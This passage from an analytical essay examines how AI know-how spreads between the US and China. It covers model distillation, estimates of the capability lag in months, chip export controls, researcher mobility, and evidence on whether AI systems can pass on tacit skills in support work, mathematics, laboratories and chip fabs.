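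The ministry is right that distillation goes both ways. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its model. But Kimi is open, and Anthropic and OpenAI forbid such use of their models. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips and uses the accusations to argue for them, so it isn't neutral. Still, its account is specific, and the ministry's general denial doesn't address the details.

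### How much distillation passes on

How much distillation helped the Chinese companies is a separate question from whether they did it. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that MiniMax and Moonshot could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is about 1% of what DeepSeek used to train V4, but a lot for post-training, the later stage when developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of this kind. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter.

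DeepSeek's experiments show how much a model can learn from another model's answers alone. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on the output of its reasoning model R1, a method called distillation, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that across a broad range of tasks, distillation can reduce the compute a company needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten, which is roughly the compute advantage of the leading American companies.

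Distillation can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever succeeded. The model has to make these attempts itself, so a company needs the chips and software to run them. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers do more of this training. He also says that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, for reasons nobody fully understands.

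Beren's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also denies that distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing it would be a temporary setback, mostly for the independent companies. The American agencies disagree and consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

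*ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. This is partial evidence that distillation saves time but that a company can do without it, at least if it has as much data and money as ByteDance.

### Researchers who change employers

Researchers carry know-how between AI companies, as engineers did between chipmakers. Epoch AI notes that researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral in France, and from universities and smaller companies to the leading ones. The leading companies pay more, with a junior researcher earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

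Some researchers return to China after training abroad, including Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. But foreign experience seems less necessary in AI than in chipmaking, where the EUV project in Shenzhen reportedly depended on former ASML engineers. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, however, and could have taught the others.

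The Chinese government apparently thinks its researchers now know things worth protecting. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Officials may also have feared that the United States would detain these people. Soviet travel restrictions kept computer specialists from learning abroad, and China's restrictions could similarly limit what its researchers learn, though a researcher in Hangzhou can read far more online than a Soviet engineer could in a library.

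### How quickly others rediscover it

Some people think there is little AI know-how to protect because competent outsiders soon work it out. Epoch AI gives two examples. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, some using several times less compute for training. Hugging Face says two or three people with enough chips could probably now train a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024.

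Earlier attempts took more work. After OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, Hugging Face organised an open project to build a model of the same size. Dozens of contributors spent a year on its software and data. The resulting model, BLOOM, was a functional duplication, like the Soviet bloc's ES computers. Matching GPT-3's size didn't guarantee the same quality.

These examples show that knowledge about existing models spreads fast, but they are all successes, and teams that fail to reproduce a model seldom write about it. The Llama 3 estimate also applies only to people who already know how to train models and can use software and data that others have since published. Work that two or three people can do today may have needed a large team when Llama 3 was new.

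AI know-how can be deep and still be rediscovered quickly, because AI experiments take little time. Hugging Face's standard trial took a day and a half on eight chips, while chipmakers and lithography companies may wait weeks or months for a result. An AI team can therefore make many more mistakes in a year and still catch up, provided it has enough chips to run the experiments.

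## How quickly frontier AI has spread between countries

Soviet copies of American microprocessors appeared four to seven years after the originals. In frontier AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, according to Epoch AI. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

### How to compute a lag in months

Researchers compare AI models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Epoch AI combines many of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a simple version of it. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of completing the task is

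p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

A model has an even chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its capability. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so models can be compared even if they weren't all given exactly the same tests.

Epoch AI measures the lag in months by taking the best Chinese score on a given day and counting back to the last day when the leading American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. In mid-December 2025 the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3. The first American model to beat that by more than a point was OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April with a score of 146.8, which made the lag eight months. It would have grown to nine by mid-January if no better Chinese model had appeared, so the estimated lag can be much longer just before a Chinese release than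 just after.

A gap in points can also give a different impression from a lag in months. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, according to Epoch AI. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, a trend Epoch AI calls linear, and at that rate gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. The measured lag was probably shorter because the leaders had recently jumped ahead. If a leader gains 8 points at once, the gap in points grows immediately, but the lag in months grows only as time passes.

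This method measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Another approach is to estimate when the follower will reach the leader's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives both estimates for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. K3 was about five months behind by the first measure. For the second, the trend in Chinese scores would not reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after that model's launch. The second figure is a forecast and much less certain, but it is more useful for planning around how long a lead will last.

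### Why the estimates differ

The main recent estimates come from government testers and from scaling01, a pseudonymous blogger. They include CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study of hacking skills by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Chinese model | Basis of the estimate | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
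| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's benchmarks | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI's benchmarks | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's hacking tests | 4 to 7 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01 | 1 to 3 |
| Kimi K3 | Preliminary ECI, by scaling01 | 4 to 6 |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did about equally well on public mathematics and science tests; on one set of difficult science questions, V4 scored 90% and Opus 91%. But on a partly secret set of abstract puzzles, V4 scored 46% and Opus 63%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 60%.

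A company can train a model, deliberately or not, for the kinds of question on well-known tests, but not easily for a test it has never seen. Z.ai ranked its GLM-5.2 model between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, so its choices also deserve some suspicion. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and the British tests of GLM-5.2 showed a similar lag.

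Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows that a model can match the leaders at one task and be well behind at another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat the best available American models at building web pages. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who concluded that China had caught up. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a test with 41 known flaws in a web browser's software. K3 did not run arbitrary code, the most serious kind of attack, through any of them, whereas the strongest models did so through 20 on average. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, adds that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice, and that its preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is exactly on the existing trend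 for Chinese models.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, down from 10–15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3% in October. Such a gap can shrink because the tests have become too easy. If two models score 96% and 97% on a test, the scores give almost no evidence of which is better at harder work.

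Unreleased models also distort the estimates. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public had to wait until 9 June for Fable 5, which is probably a smaller model derived from it. Counting from the public release leaves out those three and a half months. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, though scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding more back in July because of legal uncertainty about dangerous capabilities.

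A backward lag of four to eight months seems the best estimate for mid-2026. It may be longer now, because OpenAI has since released GPT-6. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

### Methods spread faster than chips

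Part of the lag would remain even if companies had no secrets. Epoch AI points out that even if a company understood a rival's new method on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. It would also need enough chips, which depend on manufacturing skills that have always been slow to transfer. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of its most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them.

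In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, about 16 times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Greater efficiency doesn't by itself remove an advantage in compute. If a published method halves the compute everybody needs to train a model, a company with ten times as many chips as another still has ten times as many.

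But more compute doesn't automatically make a better model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took more than 100 times as much compute as training Kimi K2 Thinking, yet Grok 4 scored only about two points higher on the ECI. Companies also use compute to run experiments and to serve the finished model. A company with ten times as many chips as its rival can try ten ideas in the time the rival tries one, and can then serve roughly ten times as many users with a model of the same size.

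China can't easily make up the shortage at home. According to a separate analysis by Epoch AI, controls on chipmaking equipment make it expensive to produce enough chips, and the software for Chinese AI chips is unstable and badly documented compared with Nvidia's. Low and colleagues expected Chinese EUV machines to reach large-scale use in the late 2030s. So a training method can reach Chinese companies within months, but China may need more than a decade to be able to make the best chips for it.

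### Have the export controls worked?

Supporters of the controls can point to complaints from Chinese developers such as Tang Jie of Z.ai, who said that the gap with American AI may be widening. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that chip shortages slow each round of improvement, and that the American lead is large in coding agents, programs that do software work on their own. Epoch AI expects the controls to keep the gap from narrowing much over the next two or three years, but is less sure about what happens after that.

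Critics of the controls can reply that the lag hasn't grown. Epoch AI put it at 14 months in May 2024, well after the controls began, and all later estimates are shorter. Chinese companies may also have learned to use less compute because chips were scarce. Bloomberg Intelligence says American companies rely on plentiful Nvidia chips while Chinese companies make do with less, and Epoch AI thinks a shortage of compute encourages risky experiments with compute-saving methods. The controls also send customers to China's own chip and equipment makers, which need the experience.

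Neither side can show what would have happened without the controls. With more chips, Moonshot might have matched the leaders, or it might have had less reason to be efficient. Chinese companies have also got around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them in other countries' data centres.

The lag between countries' best models is probably a poor test of chip export controls. A company short of chips is likely to save them for its most important model, so the shortage would first reduce how many experiments it runs and how many customers it can serve.

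### Being near the frontier and using AI widely

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments pay too much attention to which country is ahead. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a technology with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity or the computer, makes a country much richer only after many industries adopt it, which takes decades. The country that spreads the technology best through its industries therefore gains the most, whether or not it invented the technology. To do this, it needs many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

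Ding's main evidence is historical. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other industrial countries by spreading machine tools and standardised production through its factories. In a 2023 article he argues that the Soviet Union's impressive research hid its weakness at putting inventions to use, and that observers overrate China for the same reason. Chinese businesses, for example, had been slow to take up cloud computing and industrial software.

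The Soviet computer industry, which made far fewer machines than IBM and supported them poorly, fits his argument well. But a few historical cases can't prove a general law, and the United States in 1900 had other advantages, including a huge domestic market.

AI may spread more easily than advanced manufacturing because its users need less equipment. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that for 98% of customers the best model isn't worth 10 to 20 times the price. One long hacking test cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but these models differ in ability. When CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the test.

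Cheap models that anyone can download should help businesses in China and elsewhere adopt AI. But they don't supply staff who know how to reorganise a factory or an office around it, and Ding thinks that knowledge matters most. Usage figures so far are weak evidence of adoption. Chinese models are among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, but Epoch AI notes that most Claude users probably don't use OpenRouter to access it.

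### What China wants to keep at home

China's government wants to keep some of its AI know-how from spreading. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. The proposed bans include the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work. The draft also lists methods for designing AI chips made of several pieces placed side by side or stacked.

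According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft export controls apply when a company installs a model containing restricted technology in another country, but not when it lets foreigners use the model over the internet. Technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt, and other open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register some transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

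Officials call the revision routine and say it isn't aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that they also mention concerns about misuse and national security. The draft suggests that the government thinks it can still hold back unpublished methods, sensitive data and chip designs, but has accepted that it can't recall what is already public.

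Critics of American export controls in the 1970s complained that officials focused on products and neglected know-how. The Chinese draft comes close to doing the opposite, since it controls the technology behind the product but lets foreigners use the product itself. This leaves a gap, because foreign companies could still distil the models.

### How well the Soviet comparison fits

Open publication helps Chinese AI companies more than it helped Soviet engineers, because an AI paper may come with code and weights that work immediately. Chinese companies also learn from each other. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, by aiproem, relays an explanation from people in the industry that DeepSeek publishes a model close to the frontier and the others improve it with further training. Soviet secrecy discouraged this kind of sharing. China also does a great deal of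 research itself, and accounts for 41% of the top AI papers in Stanford figures reported by Caixin Global (2026).

Researchers in the two countries also have more contact than Soviet and American engineers did, though China's limits on their travel could reduce it.

Chinese customers who dislike one AI model can switch to another, which no Soviet computer user could do. This gives Chinese companies a reason to improve that Soviet factories lacked. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, compared with three American leaders. Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, but it had doubled every year since 2022, and investors valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026.

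AI changes so quickly that a lag of a few months matters more than it would in chipmaking. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a country eight months behind would have models that can complete tasks only a quarter as long as the leader's can. A Soviet memory chip two generations behind would have held a sixteenth as much data as the leader's. The Soviet lag was therefore still worse, but by much less than comparing months with years suggests.

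The two cases are most alike in their dependence on imported machines. Both countries bought some of their equipment through intermediaries, and neither could make equally good machines in quantity. But a Soviet factory with a smuggled furnace still had to learn how to make chips with it, whereas an Nvidia chip arrives ready to use, with good software. An AI developer doesn't need to know how to make the chip, and can even rent one that stays abroad.

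The Soviet experience is therefore a poor guide to how soon a Chinese company can match an American model, but a fairly good one to how long China will need to make the chips.

### What each side concludes

People who want tighter export controls argue that chips are the best thing to restrict because methods spread anyway. They think Chinese companies have kept up through loopholes and distillation, as Quantum Zeitgeist's *Distillation Attacks Let China Nearly Match US AI Models* reports, so stopping both should lengthen the lag. Even a lag of a few months can be useful. AISI, which puts it at four to seven months, treats it as time for defenders to fix their systems before anyone can download equally capable hacking tools.

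Opponents of the controls think a lead of a few months isn't worth the lost sales and the encouragement to Chinese chipmakers. Some would rather help American businesses use AI more widely, which Ding's work supports. The controls may still be useful, because a country short of chips may also find it harder to spread AI through its economy.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how the gap between American and Chinese AI would change if American companies slowed down for the sake of safety, as some people want. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and returning researchers. If the American part is large, Chinese progress would slow too, and a pause would shrink the lead less than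 the present lag suggests. If it's small, Chinese companies could catch up in months. Published estimates of the lag can't be used to tell the two parts apart. Better evidence would come from Chinese companies that lose access to American models while their supply of chips stays the same.

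## Whether AI systems can pass on know-how

The workers at the Tangshan steel plant had Soviet blueprints but nobody to ask about them. An AI model can answer questions about a drawing, examine a photograph of a faulty part, and learn from records of skilled work without anyone first turning them into rules. If models can pass on know-how that documents leave out, receiving countries will need fewer teachers and may catch up faster than the earlier cases suggest.

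### Learning from the best workers' conversations

The best evidence that AI can pass on know-how comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by text chat for a business software company. The customers were small American businesses, but 89% of the workers were outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. The company gave some workers an assistant based on GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. The assistant's developer had trained it further on past chats labelled with their outcomes, giving extra weight to top performers' chats. The assistant followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore.

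Workers got the assistant at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because there were only two trainers and the budget was limited. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare workers who had the assistant with those who didn't have it yet. The number of problems solved per hour rose by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New workers with the assistant did as well after two months as workers without it did after more than six. Managers chose who went first, which could have biased the comparison, but an analysis based on when each team first got access gave similar or larger gains.

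The assistant probably spread the habits of the best workers, such as asking more questions before offering a solution, without anyone stating them as rules. Workers also seem to have kept some of the skill. When technical failures cut off the suggestions, people who had used the assistant for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Only those who had followed its advice closely showed this gain, and the estimate is imprecise because such failures were rare.

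The experts are a weak point of this method. They followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, even though the suggestions made their work slightly worse, and the developer trained later versions on their chats. The assistant could eventually run short of new solutions to learn from, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no decline during their study. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a customer service field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the routines of top performers.

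A model may even be able to put into words what experts can't. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o conversations in which a child had made a mistake in mathematics, along with replies from novice and expert tutors, and asked it to infer the steps the experts were following. Groups of 85 to 99 people who had never tutored mathematics then wrote replies to other mistakes. Those who had read the model's steps scored closer to the experts than those who had read the experts' own account, which earlier researchers had drawn from interviews.

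GPT-4o also graded the replies, with experienced tutors rating a sample as a check, and nobody tested whether children learned more. Much of what the model learned was how to phrase a reply. Still, the result counts against Tsoukas's view that nobody can extract tacit knowledge. The result may not extend to manual skills, because a tutor's typed reply records nearly everything the tutor did, while a lathe operator's feel for the cut goes unrecorded unless somebody fits sensors to the lathe.

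### Writing out a proof in full

Mathematics shows how far AI can go with knowledge that people have written down incompletely. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The proof that the list is complete runs to about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, and few people have mastered all of it. The Chinese reporter 韩 (2026) explains in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that mathematicians in this field leave out conditions they have already stated and expect readers to notice when two definitions are equivalent. Outsiders may not know about these gaps, which insiders fill without thinking.

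In October 2026 Axiom Math finished rewriting the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. The team had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. According to the project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, one published argument was flawed, and the new proof uses a different one.

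MacKenzie and Spinardi feared that knowledge of weapons design would disappear as its holders retired. Knowledge that might have been lost in the same way is now in a form that anyone can copy and check. It is also easier to build on. In November Axiom released a similar version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. People and AI agents can import its theorems directly into new proofs, according to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*.

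A reader of the classification code mainly gains certainty that the theorem is true. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about four years, and the reader still might not know why the original mathematicians chose their approach. The agents also began with a huge written literature, whereas they would have much less to start from in a factory whose operators never recorded how they cleared a fault.

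### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory work is a harder test because the learner needs manual skill as well as information. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five biology tasks. They randomly assigned about half to use the internet and the leading AI models, and the rest to use the internet alone. Participants received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

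Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference isn't statistically significant, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The result is consistent with AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. This suggests that AI helped modestly, but that eight weeks was too short for more people to complete the tasks as a result.

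Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows how to hold and move things. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at one of the core tasks, which experts had expected to be difficult without a mentor. So ordinary video may already teach some skills that people used to learn only in person.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, mostly with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Today's models are far more capable, so the trial is poor evidence of what a novice could do with AI in December 2026. But the age of the models can't fully explain the result, because the support workers gained a lot from a much older one. Their assistant was trained on records of their own job, and they could see within minutes how a customer reacted. The laboratory novices had general-purpose models and often couldn't recognise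 a wrong answer, and two fifths of the AI group never gave a model an image.

### Why factories are harder than proofs

An agent writing a proof can submit a step to the checker, read the error message and try again. If it got a reply every minute, it could make more than 34,000 attempts in the 24 days that Axiom's project took. A single wafer might spend all 24 days in a fab. An AI system that suggests better experiments can reduce the number of wafers engineers need, but they still have to make those wafers and wait for the test results.

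Software can reject some bad ideas early. *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) reports that language models draft chipmaking sequences fluently but include steps the available machines can't carry out or settings outside the approved range. It recommends pairing the model with a program that enforces known physical limits. Such a program can catch a temperature that would ruin the chip, but not an undiscovered interaction between two steps.

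The Korean news report *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감* (이, 2026) describes AI agents that Intel has used for eight months on the equipment that supplies its fabs with pure water, cooling, gases and chemicals. When a reading looks wrong, the agents collect the data and similar past cases, suggest a remedy and draft a work order, which an engineer has to approve. Intel now finds anomalies 30% faster, and one case saves about $7.5 million a year. Finding similar past cases used to depend partly on who remembered them, so the agents seem to pass on some experience. But they don't cover the machines that process the wafers, where most of the difficult know-how lies.

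Working out why a chip failed is more central to that know-how. *SemiFA* (2026) reports that a full analysis takes an expert days to weeks, and that senior engineers' knowledge remains uncodified. It proposes four AI agents that describe the defect, look for its cause, rate its severity and suggest changes to the recipe. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) found that general models lacked the necessary knowledge of particular methods and equipment. A chipmaker can supply some of this knowledge from its own unpublished case files.

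AI will therefore probably help most when the owner wants the transfer to succeed. A company like TSMC could train a model on years of its fault reports and send it to a new plant abroad, where staff could use it like Multiplex Electronics' binder but also ask it for explanations. A competitor would have only public models and its own records, unless it stole the company's model. A stolen model might be more useful than the documents East Germany's spies collected, because it could help the thieves interpret what they had.

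Companies with access to the best AI still hire people who have done the job before. Shilov (2026), in *Tesla hires 17-year Intel veteran responsible for billion-dollar fab startups*, thinks Tesla probably wants the engineer to oversee its work on Terafab, a planned chip factory that would use a process licensed from Intel.

Automated laboratories could remove one of the obstacles the novices faced. Work done by a robot doesn't depend on a steady hand or a mentor. The robot can also record every setting it uses, so another laboratory with the same model of robot could repeat the work from a file. This would extend what the accelerator and the PCR machine did for earlier skills. However, cells would still take days to grow, and someone would have to build and maintain the robot.

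### When AI agents do the research

AI research is closer to mathematics than to chipmaking, because most of it happens on computers and many experiments finish within days. Agents that write code and run experiments can also record each instruction, failed attempt and test result. Published papers omit most of this, as Hugging Face has complained. The Tsinghua-led system that 韩 describes, which is also working through the classification proof, records failed approaches so that its agents don't repeat them.

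A company can also train its next model on these records, which makes the experience part of the model's weights. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them perfectly. No fab has ever been able to store its engineers' experience in a file that does the work itself. If agents take over most of a company's research, someone who stole the logs and weights could gain much more of the ability to make a successor model than someone who downloads an open model does today.

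But the people directing the agents still seem to matter. Axiom credits 31 people with its proof. It has published the finished code and the initial plan it gave the agents, but a competitor can't learn from these how the staff changed course when something went wrong. The Tsinghua-led team took about seven months to complete four important theorems from the classification, while Axiom finished the whole proof in 24 days. The gap shows that two groups using AI agents on the same problem can get very different results, but it doesn't measure the skill of Axiom's staff, because Axiom may have had better models or more chips.

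Relying on agents also creates a new way to lose know-how. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip design, points out that colleagues used to pick up fragments of an expert's knowledge through code reviews, mentoring and debugging sessions. It argues that when AI does the work, knowledge that nobody has put into a form AI can use is lost permanently, however much the models improve. That claim is too strong, because Cho and colleagues' model inferred expert methods from examples, and a better model might rediscover a lost technique by experiment. The warning is more convincing where an expert leaves no examples and each experiment is slow and expensive.

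Departures from AI companies could help show where the know-how is held. If researchers who leave without any files can quickly match their old employer, people still hold most of it. If the company hardly slows down after losing them, most of it is probably in the code, logs and weights. Outsiders would need to account for how many chips the researchers and the company each had.

### What machines may be unable to learn

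Collins, who studied the laser builders, thinks models lack collective tacit knowledge. In a 2024 article, he argued that intelligence is a property of societies and criticised AI researchers for looking for it in individual brains. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) develop the argument with an example from physics. Collins had sent specialists in gravitational waves a professional-looking paper that attacked their main method, and asked whether they would follow it up. They wouldn't, some because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and others because they recognised a familiar type of crank argument or noticed something about the style.

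Physicists learn to make such judgements largely by talking to each other in small, closed groups. Collins and Thorne argue that language models miss knowledge that hasn't reached print, because they learn from written text and have no access to these conversations. In the early days of the laser, a model would have learned from the same circuit diagrams as everyone else and presumably put the capacitor on the bench. Collins and Thorne also think that models seem to improve mainly because people write more for them to learn from. For example, ChatGPT failed a trick version of a well-known probability puzzle in 2023, and later models solved it after people had discussed the failure online.

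The last claim is hard to reconcile with current models. Developers now also train them on problems where a program can check the answer, so they can improve without new human text. Axiom's project produced a new result in group theory and a way around a published error, which is more than the "librarianship" Collins and Thorne credit models with. Collins and Thorne could reply that they already accept that machines can contribute in fields where everyone agrees on the rules, and that people directed the work.

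Collins and Thorne's point about conversation is stronger, but it concerns what a model can access more than what it can do. A model could look up several of the physicists' reasons, such as the author's record and the journal's habit of citing itself. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might one day join a group of experts and learn from their talk, though they think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics. The support assistant learned from its group's conversations, and an agent at an AI company could read the messages in which researchers discuss what to try next. Collins and Thorne count emails and texts between people who know each other as a continuation of speech.

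A model might also be useful without fully belonging to the group. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares such models to markets and bureaucracies, which turn the knowledge of many people into summaries that are useful despite leaving a lot out. A buyer can learn from a rising price that copper has become scarce without knowing what happened at the mine. Similarly, an agent that had read years of a night crew's messages might warn a new plant about an unreliable instrument without understanding how the crew came to distrust it. The agent would miss anything the crew only said aloud, and a competitor's agent would have no access to the messages.
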